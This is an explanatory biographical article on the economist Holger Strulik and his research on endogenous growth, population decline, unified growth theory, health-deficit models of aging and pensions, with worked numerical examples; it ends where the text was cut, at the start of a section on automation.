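# Holger Strulik: career and research on growth, population, aging and automation

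## Training, academic posts and field of work

Holger Strulik (born 1964) is a German economist who builds mathematical models of economic growth, population change, and health and aging. He has been a professor at the University of Göttingen since April 2012. Other economists know him through his many journal articles and working papers. His page in the EconBiz library catalogue, *Holger Strulik*, lists 36 items for 2017 alone, including working papers.

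Strulik studied economics at Göttingen and in 1990 received his diploma, then the standard German university degree and about the level of a master's. It won the Gustav Hopf Award for the best diploma in economics. He received his doctorate from Göttingen in 1996, with the top grade. By then he had moved to the University of Hamburg, where he held staff posts below the rank of professor from November 1995 to August 2004. The University of Göttingen's *Prof. Dr. Holger Strulik* also lists a Marie Curie fellowship from the European Commission, which he held at Cambridge from February to November 1999.

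In 2003 Strulik completed his habilitation at Hamburg. This qualification, found mainly in German-speaking countries, follows the doctorate and gives the holder the right to teach a subject independently. Candidates submit a further thesis or a body of published papers and give a lecture to the faculty. For most of the twentieth century, German academics needed it to become full professors. Strulik's first professorial post was as associate professor in Copenhagen, from September 2004 to March 2006. He then held a professorship in Hanover until March 2012, with a year as visiting professor at Brown University in 2009–10, before returning to Göttingen.

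Strulik holds the chair in macroeconomics and development economics at the University of Göttingen. According to the university's *Chair of Macroeconomics and Development Economics*, its research covers technological progress and long-run growth, the difficulties of developing and emerging economies, and health and population economics. Its courses range from introductory macroeconomics to a seminar on the economics of the very long run.

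His grants show how far his interests have moved towards health. Since 2015 he has held four from the DFG, Germany's main public research funder, two of them joint with its Swiss counterpart. The topics include obesity and work, inequality in old age, and present bias, the tendency to give the present too much weight relative to the future. One question in the present-bias project, *Je ne regrette rien?*, is why people retire earlier than planned despite having saved less than planned. He has been an associate editor of the *Journal of Demographic Economics* since 2015 and of the *Journal of the Economics of Ageing* since 2017.

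Strulik has written much of his work with co-authors, and the University of Göttingen's *Publikationen von Prof. Dr. Holger Strulik* shows that they group fairly well by subject. He wrote with Michael Funke on growth theory during his Hamburg years, with Jacob Weisdorf and Jakob Madsen on development over centuries, and with Dierk Herzer and Sebastian Vollmer on statistical studies of fertility. His main co-authors on health and aging are Carl-Johan Dalgaard, Casper Worm Hansen, Johannes Schünemann, Timo Trimborn, Ana Abeliansky and Volker Grossmann. Klaus Prettner and Astrid Krenz are his co-authors on automation. The University of Göttingen's *Our Team* lists Prettner, Trimborn and Abeliansky as former research associates of his chair and Schünemann as a current one.

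### Ideas, researchers and growth

Nearly all of Strulik's work on growth starts from a problem with the older theory. If an economy grows only by adding machines and buildings, each addition yields less than the last, and growth in income per person eventually stops. In his 1950s model, Robert Solow avoided this by assuming that technology improves at a rate set outside the model, which leaves the main cause of growth unexplained.

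Two lines of theory tried to make growth endogenous, meaning determined inside the model by people's choices. One relies on human capital, the skills and knowledge of workers. In the Uzawa–Lucas model, as Hartwig (2009) describes it, people split their time between production and education, and income can keep growing as long as they keep spending time on education. The other relies on R&D. In R&D-based growth models, income grows because paid researchers produce new technology. Later models of this kind followed Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Aghion and Howitt (2008) explain in *Product Variety* that innovation in Romer's model raises productivity by adding new products, which need not be better than the old ones.

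The core of an R&D-based model is a rule for how fast ideas arrive:

new ideas = δ × A^φ × (researchers)^λ

A is the stock of existing ideas, such as product designs, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponent φ (phi) determines how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas help researchers find new ones; if it is negative, new ideas are harder to find because the easy discoveries were made first. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and allows for duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". Gómez (2011), in *Stages of Economic Development in an Innovation-Education Growth Model*, gives the intuition that when two laboratories pursue the same discovery, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of distinct results.

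What matters for income is the growth rate of A, so divide both sides by A:

growth rate of ideas = δ × A^(φ−1) × (researchers)^λ

Romer set φ = 1 (and λ = 1). The stock A then drops out, and growth equals δ times the number of researchers. If a million researchers produce 2% growth, two million produce 4%. A big country should therefore outgrow a small one that is otherwise identical, and a subsidy that moves people into laboratories should permanently raise the growth rate.

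Charles Jones objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the facts did not look like this. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen roughly fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and growth had not speeded up. His remedy was to put φ below 1. Now A stays in the equation, and it works as a brake. With φ = 0.5, an economy that knows four times as many ideas gets half as much growth out of the same research staff. To keep growth steady the staff has to expand, and since researchers cannot for ever become a larger share of the population, in the end their number can only grow as fast as the population does. Write n for population growth, and long-run growth is

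(1 + n)^(λ/(1−φ)) − 1

If n = 1%, λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and growth is about 2% a year, since 1.01² = 1.0201. If n = 0, the formula gives zero growth. New ideas still arrive, but each year's batch is smaller relative to what people already know. The research subsidy also loses its lasting effect on growth. It raises growth for a while and leaves income permanently higher, but growth then returns to the rate that population growth determines.

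Romer's version requires φ to be exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence, and Jones's version makes prosperity depend on a growing population.

### The growth model with Funke

Strulik's best-known early paper, *On Endogenous Growth with Physical Capital, Human Capital and Product Variety* (Funke and Strulik, 2000), deals with this choice by holding population constant and letting human capital grow. Its model combines all three sources of growth named in the title. New products depend only on the human capital that works in research, so in the notation above φ = 0, λ = 1 and human capital replaces the number of researchers. In the long run, ideas grow at the same rate as human capital, and growth can continue without a rising population. However, the model assumes that education never runs into diminishing returns. This replaces Romer's assumption about research with one about education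 that is almost as exact.

In the model, a developing economy first accumulates only physical capital, then starts to invest in skills, and finally in research. Firms begin research once a patent is worth more than the wages they must pay to develop the product. This must eventually happen because, in the skill-building stage, the wage per unit of human capital levels off while the market for a new product keeps growing.

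The framework caught on, with 138 citations of the working-paper version alone in the economics index EconPapers. Lutz Arnold published a comment in the same journal within the year, and Gómez's *Transitional Dynamics in an Endogenous Growth Model with Physical Capital, Human Capital* (2005) corrected both Arnold and the original. Under the conditions that Funke and Strulik had stated, an economy starting from an arbitrary point would reach its long-run path only by chance. Their computed transition was also wrong because they had solved the skill-building stage and the research stage separately and then joined them, which left jumps between the stages that rational households would not have chosen.

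In 2011 Gómez took up a historical objection to the sequence itself. In Britain mass schooling came after industrialisation, and formal education contributed little to the first phase of the Industrial Revolution. Maurizio Iacopetta had argued in 2010 that the same model could put innovation before education, but Gómez found errors in those simulations as well. One chart showed a transition of more than 150 years, although the parameters implied that the economy would cover half the distance in about 3.4 years. When solved correctly, the model tends to converge too quickly or oscillate in a way no real economy does. Gómez got a more realistic path, with innovation first, by adding the duplication effect (λ below 1) and diminishing returns to each person's study time.

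The objection is stronger for Britain than for the countries that followed it. Gómez notes evidence from Prussia that basic schooling may have been crucial there, because a latecomer needs it to adopt technology from elsewhere. The model's lasting contribution is probably its set-up, in which skills and research reinforce each other, much more than its order of events. Strulik continued to use the set-up. *The Role of Human Capital and Population Growth in R&D-based Models* (Strulik, 2005) adds human capital to a model with growing population, so that economic growth no longer depends on population alone.

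### Calibration, and a forecast for eastern Germany

In the other Hamburg project, Funke and Strulik first studied whether incomes in the West German states had converged between 1970 and 1994, and then studied the much larger gap that reunification had opened. The second study used calibration, a method most of Strulik's later papers rely on. To calibrate a model is to choose its parameters so that its output matches selected real-world figures.

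Funke and Strulik (1999), in *Growth and Convergence in a Two-Region Model of Unified Germany*, assume that private capital moves freely to wherever it earns more, while roads, networks and other public capital stay in place. Investors therefore follow infrastructure, and the ratio of eastern to western output per head comes to equal the ratio of eastern to western infrastructure per head. Even before any numbers are put in, the model implies that the gap never closes if the government spends the same share of each region's tax revenue on infrastructure. The poorer region has to get a larger share until it has caught up.

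They used a calibrated model to estimate how long eastern Germany would take to narrow the gap with the West. Some parameters came straight from statistics, such as an eastern population a quarter the size of the western one. For the effect of infrastructure on output, they took a value from the middle of the published estimates, most of which lay between 0.1 and 0.3. They chose the rest so that the model's long-run state resembled West Germany before 1990, with growth of 1.75% a year (the 1980s average) and a capital stock worth about 2.7 years of output. The simulated East started at 40% of the western level in 1992. It reached 80% after about 20 years in the most favourable case, and after about 30 if governments cut infrastructure spending sooner as the gap narrowed. They wrote that the date "is guesswork, of course".

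The model was fairly accurate for a few years. It put eastern productivity at 63% of the western level in 1999, and *The Nasty Gap*, from the Halle economic research institute IWH, gives eastern income per head as 65% of the western level ten years after the fall of the Wall. Convergence then nearly stopped, falling short of even the model's slow scenario. Röhl's *What has been achieved in Eastern Germany* puts output per head in the five eastern states at 72% of the western level after 35 years, and Economics Observatory's *Germany's reunification* gives 66% for 2023.

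Röhl's explanations are an unfavourable population trend, too few large companies with their own research departments, and a lack of big cities that attract high-tech firms. The model includes none of these, though Funke and Strulik said they had left out migration and the quality of eastern workers' skills. They expected migration, if anything, to speed up convergence.

A calibrated model can still show whether a mechanism is strong enough to produce an effect of the observed size, and it allows one policy to be changed while everything else stays the same. The ten-year difference between the two spending rules comes from such a comparison and depends on the mechanism being right. Calibration cannot establish that it is right. Reproducing 1.75% growth is not a test of a model whose parameters were chosen to give 1.75%. The 1999 figure was a better test because nobody had fitted the model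 to it, and the forecast was wrong.

The same difficulty affects the choice between Romer and Jones. Both equations can match an economy that grew by 2% last year, so that figure doesn't help in choosing between them. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth stays at 2% forever in Romer's model, but in Jones's, with φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, it falls to 1% after a century and 0.5% after three. Even several decades of data on a constant research workforce would show only a modest slowdown.

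## Economic growth, population and long-run development

Strulik's way out of the choice between Romer and Jones is to argue that research depends on the total stock of human capital and not on the number of people. If L is the number of workers and h the human capital of the average worker, the total is

H = h × L

Total human capital (H) can grow while the population (L) stands still or falls, provided human capital per person (h) rises fast enough. Income can then keep rising as the population shrinks. This matters in practice because women in the rich countries that do most of the world's research now average fewer than 2.1 children, the number at which a population replaces itself.

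In his 2005 paper, Strulik made this case with a model in which research both adds new products and improves existing ones. Faster accumulation of human capital always raises growth in this model, while faster population growth can raise or lower it. More people can mean more researchers, but newcomers arrive without skills and lower the average skill level. However, the model takes population growth as given, so it cannot explain why births fall or show whether the same cause also raises education.

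### Fewer children, more schooling

*The past and future of knowledge-based growth* (Strulik, Prettner and Fürnkranz-Prskawetz, 2013) filled this gap with a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on educating each of them. In the working paper version (Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz, 2012), parents care about their own consumption, the number of their children and each child's education. Every child takes up time that the parents could spend earning, and schooling costs money.

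While incomes are low, parents do not pay for schooling, and children learn only what they pick up from watching adults work. Once income passes a threshold, parents begin to pay for schooling. As income rises further, they pay for more schooling per child and have fewer children, until family size settles at a lower limit, which can be below replacement.

Total human capital rises because having fewer children also leaves parents more time for paid work, and they spend part of the extra earnings on schooling. If they only spread the same school budget over fewer children, the increase in schooling per child would exactly offset the fall in the number of children, and total human capital would stay the same.

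Here is an example with invented numbers. Take 100 couples, and suppose that each child costs its parents €8,000 in lost earnings.

| | Two children per couple | 1.5 children per couple |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the next generation | 200 | 150 |
| Schooling per child | €6,000 | €9,000 |
| Total spending on schooling | €1.2 million | €1.35 million |

A couple with two children spends €12,000 on schooling, or €6,000 per child. With 1.5 children, the average couple earns €4,000 more and spends €1,500 of that on schooling, which brings the total to €13,500, or €9,000 per child. There are 25% fewer children, and spending per child is 50% higher. If skills rise in proportion to spending, the smaller generation has 12.5% more human capital in total than the larger one would have had. If 50% more spending raises skills by only 20%, the smaller generation has 10% less (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, against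 2).

Strulik and colleagues show that total human capital grows faster if births fall because parents come to care more about education or less about family size. If births fall only because children take up more of their parents' time, total human capital grows at the same rate as before.

Putting human capital into Jones's formula for long-run growth changes it in one place. Leaving duplication aside, and writing g for the growth rate of human capital per person, the growth rate of ideas becomes

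((1 + g) × (1 + n))^(1/(1−φ)) − 1

With g = 0, this is Jones's result. If g is 1.5%, n is −0.5% (population shrinks by 0.5% a year) and φ is 0.5, then ideas grow by about 2% a year. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the argument works with small yearly gains in skill per person, as long as the gains never stop.

Duplication makes the model still more favourable to small populations. Strulik and colleagues assume that duplication depends on the number of workers, not their skill, because one person will not develop the same idea twice. With the degree of duplication they chose, doubling the workforce raises research output by only about 15%, whereas doubling each worker's skill doubles it. This assumption is optimistic about the benefits of skill, because two better-trained laboratories working on the same problem will each find more, but more of their findings may overlap.

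### How well the model fits the twentieth century

The main evidence in the paper is what Strulik and colleagues call the productivity reversal. For most of history, population and productivity grew together, but in the twentieth century productivity grew faster where population grew more slowly. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Across 67 countries between 1940 and 2000, a one-percentage-point lower rate of labour force growth was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 points higher. The figure was 1.1 for the OECD countries. The G-7 estimate was similar but could easily be due to chance, since it used only 36 observations and had no data for Germany.

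Strulik and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations cannot rule out that population growth helps productivity, since productivity may also affect population growth. Their long-run data for the G-7 are also mixed. Population growth and productivity growth rose together until about 1920, after which population growth fell while productivity growth kept rising. Both declined from the 1970s to 2000, which fits Jones's theory at least as well as Strulik's.

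They then calibrated the model to an average G-7 country, with 3.8 children per couple before the demographic transition (the historical shift from high to low death and birth rates) and 1.78 after it. In the simulation, births begin to fall in 1910, which is about right, and schooling closely follows the real figures from 1960 to 2000. But mass education starts about two generations too late, and productivity grows about twice as fast as it really did.

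The forecasts are the opposite of Jones's. If fertility falls to 1.5 children per couple, productivity growth stays high for almost the whole of the twenty-first century. If fertility recovers to 2.5 because people want larger families, productivity growth eventually drops to almost zero. The high growth is temporary, though, because years of schooling level off in the simulation and human capital per person then grows by only about 0.3% a year. The paper's formula and parameter values imply long-run income growth of less than 1% a year.

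Strulik returned to the question in *Long-Run Economic Growth Despite Population Decline* (2024), which he wrote alone. *Depopulation Fears Are Overblown* (2026), a blog essay about a 2024 Göttingen paper on this subject that it does not name, reports a much stronger result. Income per person can grow by nearly 2% a year, about the American average for the twentieth century, even with population falling by 0.5% a year. The model reproduces American trends in fertility, education and income over that century, and the result holds even if each extra year of education adds less than the one before. Since people cannot keep extending their education, growth has to come from increases in the value of what they learn in a given time. The essay gives the example of a medical degree, which teaches more today than it did fifty years ago because there is more medicine to learn.

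Strulik has since applied the argument to climate change. In *The Fertility Transition and Directed Technical Change towards Green Growth*, Beulmann and Strulik (2025) argue that low birth rates raised income, and with it CO2 emissions, in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They also argue that a smaller but better educated workforce can move to green growth earlier, but only if research shifts towards clean technology.

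### Jones's case that growth ends

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, starts from the same low birth rates and reaches the opposite conclusion. Many growth models assume a constant or rising population. Jones found that if population keeps falling instead, living standards in standard models stop rising as the population shrinks towards zero. Even a society that adopts the best possible policy can reach this outcome if it acts too late.

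The argument holds even if ideas do not get harder to find. In Romer's version, with φ = 1, suppose growth is 2% this year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. Growth is 1.98% next year and keeps shrinking in step with the workforce. All future growth adds up to a finite amount, so the stock of ideas levels off at about seven times its present size. With φ = 0.5, it levels off at about four times. Old ideas remain, so people do not become poorer, but there are too few people left to add many new ones.

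The usual substitutes for more people cannot sustain growth forever either. Workers can move from production into research only until none are left to move, and the length of a life limits how long people can stay in school. Jones can therefore accept that education raised growth in the twentieth century and still expect stagnation.

The two sides disagree about whether human capital per person can keep raising research output once years of schooling stop increasing. Strulik and colleagues think it can, because they assume that each generation passes on its knowledge multiplied by a constant greater than one. They admit that nobody can say whether this will continue forever, but they find it easier to imagine than endless population growth, since people need space and the value of knowledge has no physical limit.

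Their case is weaker than this comparison suggests. Like the blog essay, they use the example of medicine, which is worth more to learn now than it was a century ago. If that is because researchers have discovered more medicine, then h rises because A, the stock of ideas, rises. Suppose h equals A^ψ (psi), where ψ measures how strongly new ideas raise the value of an education. The research equation then contains A^(φ+ψ) multiplied by the number of researchers. This is Jones's equation with a larger exponent, so lasting growth still requires a growing population unless φ + ψ reaches 1. Strulik's conclusion holds only if human capital grows in a way that does not slow down as ideas become harder to find. Better teaching might be one such way, but teaching would have to keep improving indefinitely.

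### What the evidence can decide

The best test would measure researchers' output worldwide once years of schooling have levelled off and the number of researchers has begun to fall. Comparisons between countries are a poor substitute, because a shrinking country can use ideas from growing ones. The blog essay cites a study of 19 countries with falling populations, in most of which income per person grew faster than the world average. Sixteen of the 19 were former Soviet-bloc countries after 1990, with decades of Western technology to adopt. Their growth is weak evidence of what would happen if the countries that produce the technology shrank as well.

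Researchers can already test one step of the argument, that better education makes up for fewer children. *Does human capital compensate for population decline* (2023) estimated how falling fertility affects a country's total human capital, allowing for the extra education and health that smaller families provide. Across all countries, these gains made up for part of the loss. In countries with falling populations, the effect was weaker and, in many versions of the estimate, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results fit poorly with the 2013 model, in which the gains have to exceed the loss.

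A larger study supports Strulik's optimism but not his explanation. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* finds that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, with no loss of total output. The same pattern appears within the United States, according to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* Local areas where the birth rate in 1940 was one percentage point lower had wage growth about 15 log points (roughly 16%) higher between 1960 and 2020. Rising education does not account for the pattern. The study attributes it to technology, arguing that a shortage of workers leads firms to develop and adopt labour-saving methods.

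Models with the same ingredients also give different results, so adding education to Jones's model is not enough to reach Strulik's conclusion. Bucci and Prettner (2019) describe a group of models, including the 2013 one, in which the education effect outweighs the loss of people "under reasonable assumptions". They give a second reason for the education effect, which is that under public schooling more children mean more pupils per teacher and less money for each pupil. *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects* (Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues, 2024) shows that lower population growth can raise or reduce long-run growth, depending on whether this class-size effect exceeds a critical level. *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous R&D in Economic Growth* (Yi and Zhou, 2025) combines paid research with the same choice between more children and better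 educated ones, and its model economy passes through prosperity and aging into stagnation.

On present evidence, Strulik is probably right that a falling birth rate need not hold back income per person over the next few decades. The claim that education can sustain growth indefinitely depends on the assumed multiplier, which cannot be tested with existing data.

### The escape from pre-industrial stagnation

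The 2013 paper also belongs to unified growth theory, in which economists try to explain pre-industrial stagnation, the take-off and modern growth with one model. Before the Industrial Revolution, better technology mostly allowed more people to survive, and income per person hardly rose. Theories of modern research explain little about that period, because almost nobody did research for a living.

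In the simulation by Strulik and colleagues, technology at first improves only because people get better at their work by doing it, and it improves faster when the population is larger. By 1760 the population is large enough for paid research to be worthwhile. For the next century and a half, growth works much as Jones describes, with more people producing more ideas. Research raises wages until, in 1910, families earn enough to start paying for schooling. Births then fall, and education becomes the main source of growth. In this account, Jones's model is correct for the period from 1760 to 1910 but not for the present.

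This sequence also addresses the historical objection to Funke and Strulik's earlier model, because research now comes before mass schooling, as it did in Britain. With other parameter values, mass schooling comes first, which fits developing countries where births fell before firms did any research of their own.

Unified growth theory depends on technological progress leading parents to have fewer children and educate them better. Strulik and Jakob Madsen examined that link in *Testing unified growth theory* (2023). The link is hard to isolate because incomes rose and child mortality fell in the same period, and either could reduce births without any change in the demand for skills. The two have also worked on inequality over the very long run, and the University of Göttingen's *Publications by Prof. Dr. Holger Strulik* lists *Taking Kuznets Seriously* (2025) as their latest joint article.

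In *Population, Food, and Knowledge* (2008), Strulik and Jacob Weisdorf had already offered an explanation of the fall in births that doesn't depend on schooling. In their model, the economy produces food and manufactured goods. Since children have to eat, parents have more of them when food is cheap compared with other goods. Progress in farming makes food cheaper, so the population grows, and a larger population learns faster. Later, productivity rises faster in industry than in farming, so food becomes expensive relative to manufactured goods and parents have fewer children, even though they are richer.

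In this model the population shrinks temporarily during the twenty-first century and settles at a constant size in the very long run. If that happens, the population would not vanish as it does in Jones's scenario, but growth would still slow towards zero under his equation.

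## Health and aging

Strulik built the health deficit model with the Copenhagen economist Carl-Johan Dalgaard. In the model, people age by accumulating health problems, and they can slow the process by spending on health. They therefore choose, within limits, how long they live, just as parents in Strulik's growth models choose how many children to have and how much schooling to give them.

The model relies on the frailty index, a measure from medicine. The index is the share of a fixed list of health problems, or deficits, that a person has, from poor eyesight to a stroke. Someone with 4 problems from a list of 40 scores 0.1. Mitnitski, Mogilner and colleagues (2002), in *The Accumulation of Deficits with Age and Possible Invariants of Aging*, studied the index in a survey of 81,859 Canadians. Average deficits consisted of a constant background plus a part that grew exponentially with age.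 Women had more deficits than men of the same age but added them at a lower rate.

### How deficits build up

Dalgaard and Strulik (2014), in *Optimal Aging and Death*, turned this pattern into an economic model. The final draft, Dalgaard and Strulik (2013), gives the central equation as

yearly change in D = μ × (D − a − A × h^γ)

D is the frailty index. The rate μ (mu), which they call the force of aging, determines how fast existing deficits breed new ones. The term a stands for outside conditions that slow aging, such as clean air. Health spending is h, A measures how effective it is, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes each further euro less effective than the last. (A and h have nothing to do here with ideas or human capital.)

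Suppose *a* and health spending together offset 0.02 of the index. With μ at 0.043, the Canadian estimate for men, a man with an index of 0.06 adds 0.043 × 0.04, or about 0.0017, in a year. At 0.10 he adds twice as much. If the offset stays constant, the part of the index above it doubles every ln 2 / 0.043 years, or about 16 years. For women, μ is 0.031 and doubling takes about 22 years. The whole index takes longer to double, especially in young adults, because the offset part doesn't grow.

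### Choosing a length of life

The person in the model starts adult life at 20, earns the same wage every year and dies when D reaches a set limit. Only consumption gives satisfaction, and health matters only because it postpones death. Since extra consumption within a year adds less and less satisfaction, the person is better off consuming a little less each year to live longer. The person stops spending more on health when the extra lifetime is no longer worth the consumption given up for it.

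The person also has to decide when to spend. A deficit prevented at 30 would have bred others at 4.3% a year, but money saved at 30 earns interest. Dalgaard and Strulik assume 6% interest, so it is better to save first and let health spending rise with age, at a yearly rate of

(interest rate − μ) / (1 − γ)

They set γ at 0.19 so that this matches the 2.1% rate at which spending rises across age groups in Canada. If deficits grew faster than savings, people would do better to spend most when young, on prevention.

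Dalgaard and Strulik calibrated the rest of the model mainly to American men. In the model, raising income by a third lengthens life by only about 1.5 years, while making health spending a third more effective lengthens it by almost ten. They suggest that governments may therefore achieve more by improving medical technology and health institutions than by subsidising care. Although they didn't fit the model to the value of a person's remaining life, it gives plausible figures of about $8 million at age 25 and $2 million at 70, compared with $7 million and $2 million in an earlier study. However, the share of spending that goes to health rises too slowly with age in the model.

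### The Preston curve

In 1975 Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. On this graph, now called the Preston curve, life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries and then flattens out. Economists have argued ever since about how much of this relationship is due to income itself.

Dalgaard and Strulik entered output per worker for 65 countries in 2000 into the model, kept all other parameters at their US levels, and compared the results with men's actual life expectancy at age 20. Between the 5th and the 95th percentile of income, the actual curve rises from 46.4 to 57.9 further years of life. The model's curve rises from 47.5 to 54.8, which is 63.5% of the actual increase. In their 2011 draft, they had put the share at nearly 80%.

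The test is less demanding than it looks. They set the model so that a 20-year-old lives another 42 years without effective medicine, as in 1900, and another 55.2 years on American wages in 2000. The model's predictions for all countries poorer than the United States must fall between these two figures, so the comparison mainly tests the shape of the curve. The fit is close around the median, at 50.8 years against 51.5.

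The model also does not allow good health to raise income, or a third factor such as education to raise both. Dalgaard and Strulik left these effects out to see how strong the effect of income could be by itself. The 63.5% is best read as the share that income can explain if their mechanism and calibration are right.

### Grossman's health capital

Economists had a standard model of health long before this one. Michael Grossman (1972) treated health as capital, a stock that wears out and that people repair by investing money and time. In its simplest form, with H for health, I for investment and δ for the rate of wear,

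yearly change in H = I − δ × H

Grossman's framework explains why people buy medical care that they don't enjoy. They want health, partly because it feels good and partly because it gives them more days when they can work. Dalgaard and Strulik's basic model leaves out both benefits. Grossman's framework also offers a reason why educated people are healthier, since they may get more health out of the same care.

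In the health capital model, healthier people lose more health each year. At a depreciation rate of 5%, a person with 100 units of health loses 5 and a person with 50 loses 2.5. In the health deficit model, sicker people lose more, because existing deficits lead to new ones.

Over a lifetime this makes a large difference. Suppose early damage leaves one 20-year-old a point less healthy than another, and both then spend the same amount on health. By age 60, the gap grows to 5.6 points if μ is 4.3%, but shrinks to under 0.2 points if health capital wears out at 4.3% a year.

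Grossman accounted for faster decline in old age by letting δ rise with age. Dalgaard and Strulik accept that this can reproduce the average path of health, but object that the researcher has to choose how δ rises, whereas μ comes from medical data. They also argue that age does not in itself make people ill, and cite research showing that among the elderly, closeness to death, not age, predicts health spending. A rising δ also does not solve the original problem, because healthier people still lose more health than others of the same age.

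### Aging in ten European countries

In *How We Fall Apart*, Ana Abeliansky and Strulik (2018) used four waves of a survey of older Europeans, carried out in ten countries between 2004 and 2013. They built an index from 38 health problems for people aged 50 to 90. Among the 4,411 women and 3,332 men they followed through all four waves, deficits grew by 2.3% a year for women and 2.6% for men.

These estimates assume that the whole index grows exponentially. When Abeliansky and Strulik averaged the data by year of age and allowed for a constant background, the rates rose to 5.2% for women and 7.3% for men. These rates are higher because they apply only to the part of the index above the background. For example, if a man has 10% of the listed problems and 7.5 points of that are background, 7.3% growth in the other 2.5 points raises his total by about 0.18 points, or 1.8%.

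The higher estimates are hard to reconcile with the original model. At 7.3%, the growing part doubles in under ten years rather than 16. Dalgaard and Strulik had treated μ as a biological constant that is similar across rich countries, but the European estimates for men range from 5.4% in Italy to 10.6% in Switzerland, though the Swiss figure is imprecise.

Abeliansky and Strulik found that groups that start out healthier age faster afterwards, so that all twenty curves, for men and women in ten countries, meet at an age of about 102, twelve years above the age of the oldest people in their sample. They cautiously suggest that this may be the human life span.

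On these estimates, women have more deficits than men and also add more each year until well into their eighties. The healthier groups have higher rates, which seems to support Grossman, but a high rate applied to few deficits can produce fewer new ones than a low rate applied to many. The comparison between women and men is therefore closer to the deficit model, though the two groups differ in many other ways. A better test would compare people of the same age and sex who differ in health.

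Studies using the same survey have reached different conclusions about whether Europeans are getting healthier. Abeliansky and Strulik (2018), in *Long-Run Improvements in Human Health*, looked at 14 countries and found that people born a year later have 1.4 to 1.5% fewer deficits at the same age. At that pace, people born 48 years later have half as many. *Long-run Health Trends in Europe*, from the Munich Center for the Economics of Aging, repeated the analysis for middle-aged people and found that progress had nearly stopped among those born most recently. This held under many definitions of the index, so forecasts based on the steady trend may be unreliable.

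### From deficits to death

Benjamin Gompertz observed in 1825 that the adult death rate rises exponentially with age. In *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025) report that the rate for American men in 2010–2019 rose about 8.5% with each year of age, doubling about every eight years.

Hansen and Strulik (2025), in *How Do We Age?*, split Gompertz's law into two steps. Deficits grow exponentially with age, and the death rate rises with a power of deficits:

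death rate = constant × D^k

If D grows at rate μ, the death rate grows at k × μ. *Physiological aging around the World* (Dalgaard, Hansen and Strulik, 2022) had estimated k at 3.1 for women and 2.8 for men, so doubling a man's deficits multiplies his risk of death by about seven. Dividing 8.5% by 2.8 gives deficit growth of about 3% a year, not far from the lower of the two European estimates.

Much of this relationship follows from arithmetic, because any two quantities that grow exponentially with age will fit a power law, even if neither affects the other. When Dalgaard, Hansen and Strulik compared only people of the same age, k fell to about 1.6 for women and 1.0 for men. Deficits still predicted death, but for men, having twice as many deficits now went with twice the risk of death instead of seven times the risk. The index counts arthritis as well as heart disease, which helps explain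 why women have more deficits than men yet live longer.

Hansen and Strulik also use the formula in reverse, inferring the health of past populations, such as Australian men in 1940 and Swedish men in 1770, from their death rates. If k is 2.8, men who died at seven times the modern rate for their age would have had about twice as many deficits. The Swedish estimate is less reliable because infections killed many people in 1770 who had few deficits.

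Strulik and five co-authors also developed the unifying theory, an attempt to derive Gompertz's law from a simple mechanism. It represents the body as a network of health indicators, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, each either healthy or damaged. An indicator is more likely to fail, and less likely to recover, if those linked to it are damaged. With the parameters that Flietner and colleagues take from earlier work, an indicator fails almost eight times as fast when 20% of those linked to it are damaged as when none are. Death occurs when two especially well-connected indicators are damaged at once.

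In the network, damage spreads, whereas older theories explained aging by the gradual loss of spare parts that failed independently. The share of damaged indicators grows roughly in a straight line between the ages of 20 and 80, but the risk of failure rises exponentially with that share, so the death rate rises exponentially with age. This would explain how molecular damage can build up steadily while the risk of death accelerates.

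The mathematics needs two simplifications. The more drastic one is to treat every indicator's neighbours as an average sample of the network. The resulting formula gives a death rate that grows by 5.9% a year between ages 40 and 80, well below the real 8.5%. A computer simulation of the full network is more accurate.

The theory is not fully consistent with the earlier models, because damage grows almost linearly here while deficits grow exponentially there. The averaging also makes it impossible to study the frailty index separately. On average, about two-thirds of the indicators are damaged at death. Studies of very old people put the upper limit of the frailty index at a similar level, about 0.7, but the person in Dalgaard and Strulik's model dies at 0.10. That figure is the average man's index at the average age of death, so the model describes an average life rather than the limit of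 what a body can survive.

Flietner and colleagues also say that Gompertz's law implies no maximum age. They doubt the mortality version of the pattern from which Abeliansky and Strulik derived the age of 102, because it no longer appears in recent data and because medical progress seems able to extend the human life span.

### Pensions for people who age at different speeds

Strulik has also applied his approach to smoking, opioids, depression and self-control, according to the University of Göttingen's list of his papers. *Fair Pension Policies with Occupation-Specific Aging* (2024), written with Volker Grossmann and Johannes Schünemann, examines pensions in light of the fact that people in some jobs age faster than people in others.

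If manual workers die earlier than office workers, a pension system that applies the same rules to everyone can still treat them unequally. Suppose an office worker and a builder pay the same contributions, retire at 65 and receive €1,500 a month. If the office worker lives to 85 and the builder to 80, the office worker collects €360,000 and the builder €270,000. The government could equalize the totals by paying the builder €2,000 a month or by letting him retire at 60, though he would then contribute for five fewer years.

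In a health deficit model, a more generous pension also lengthens people's lives, since they can spend part of it on health, but the effect is probably small. In Dalgaard and Strulik's calibration, a gift of a full year's wages at age 20 lengthens life by only about three months. A higher pension could still compensate the builder for a shorter retirement.

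## The collaboration with Klaus Prettner and the turn to automation

Klaus Prettner co-wrote the 2013 growth model, and he and Strulik kept publishing together for most of the next decade. Their joint articles up to 2018 listed by the University of Göttingen stay fairly close to that model. Their subjects include whether education and health make up for falling fertility, the role of education in trade and growth, contraception and religious belief, and gender equity as a way out of poverty.

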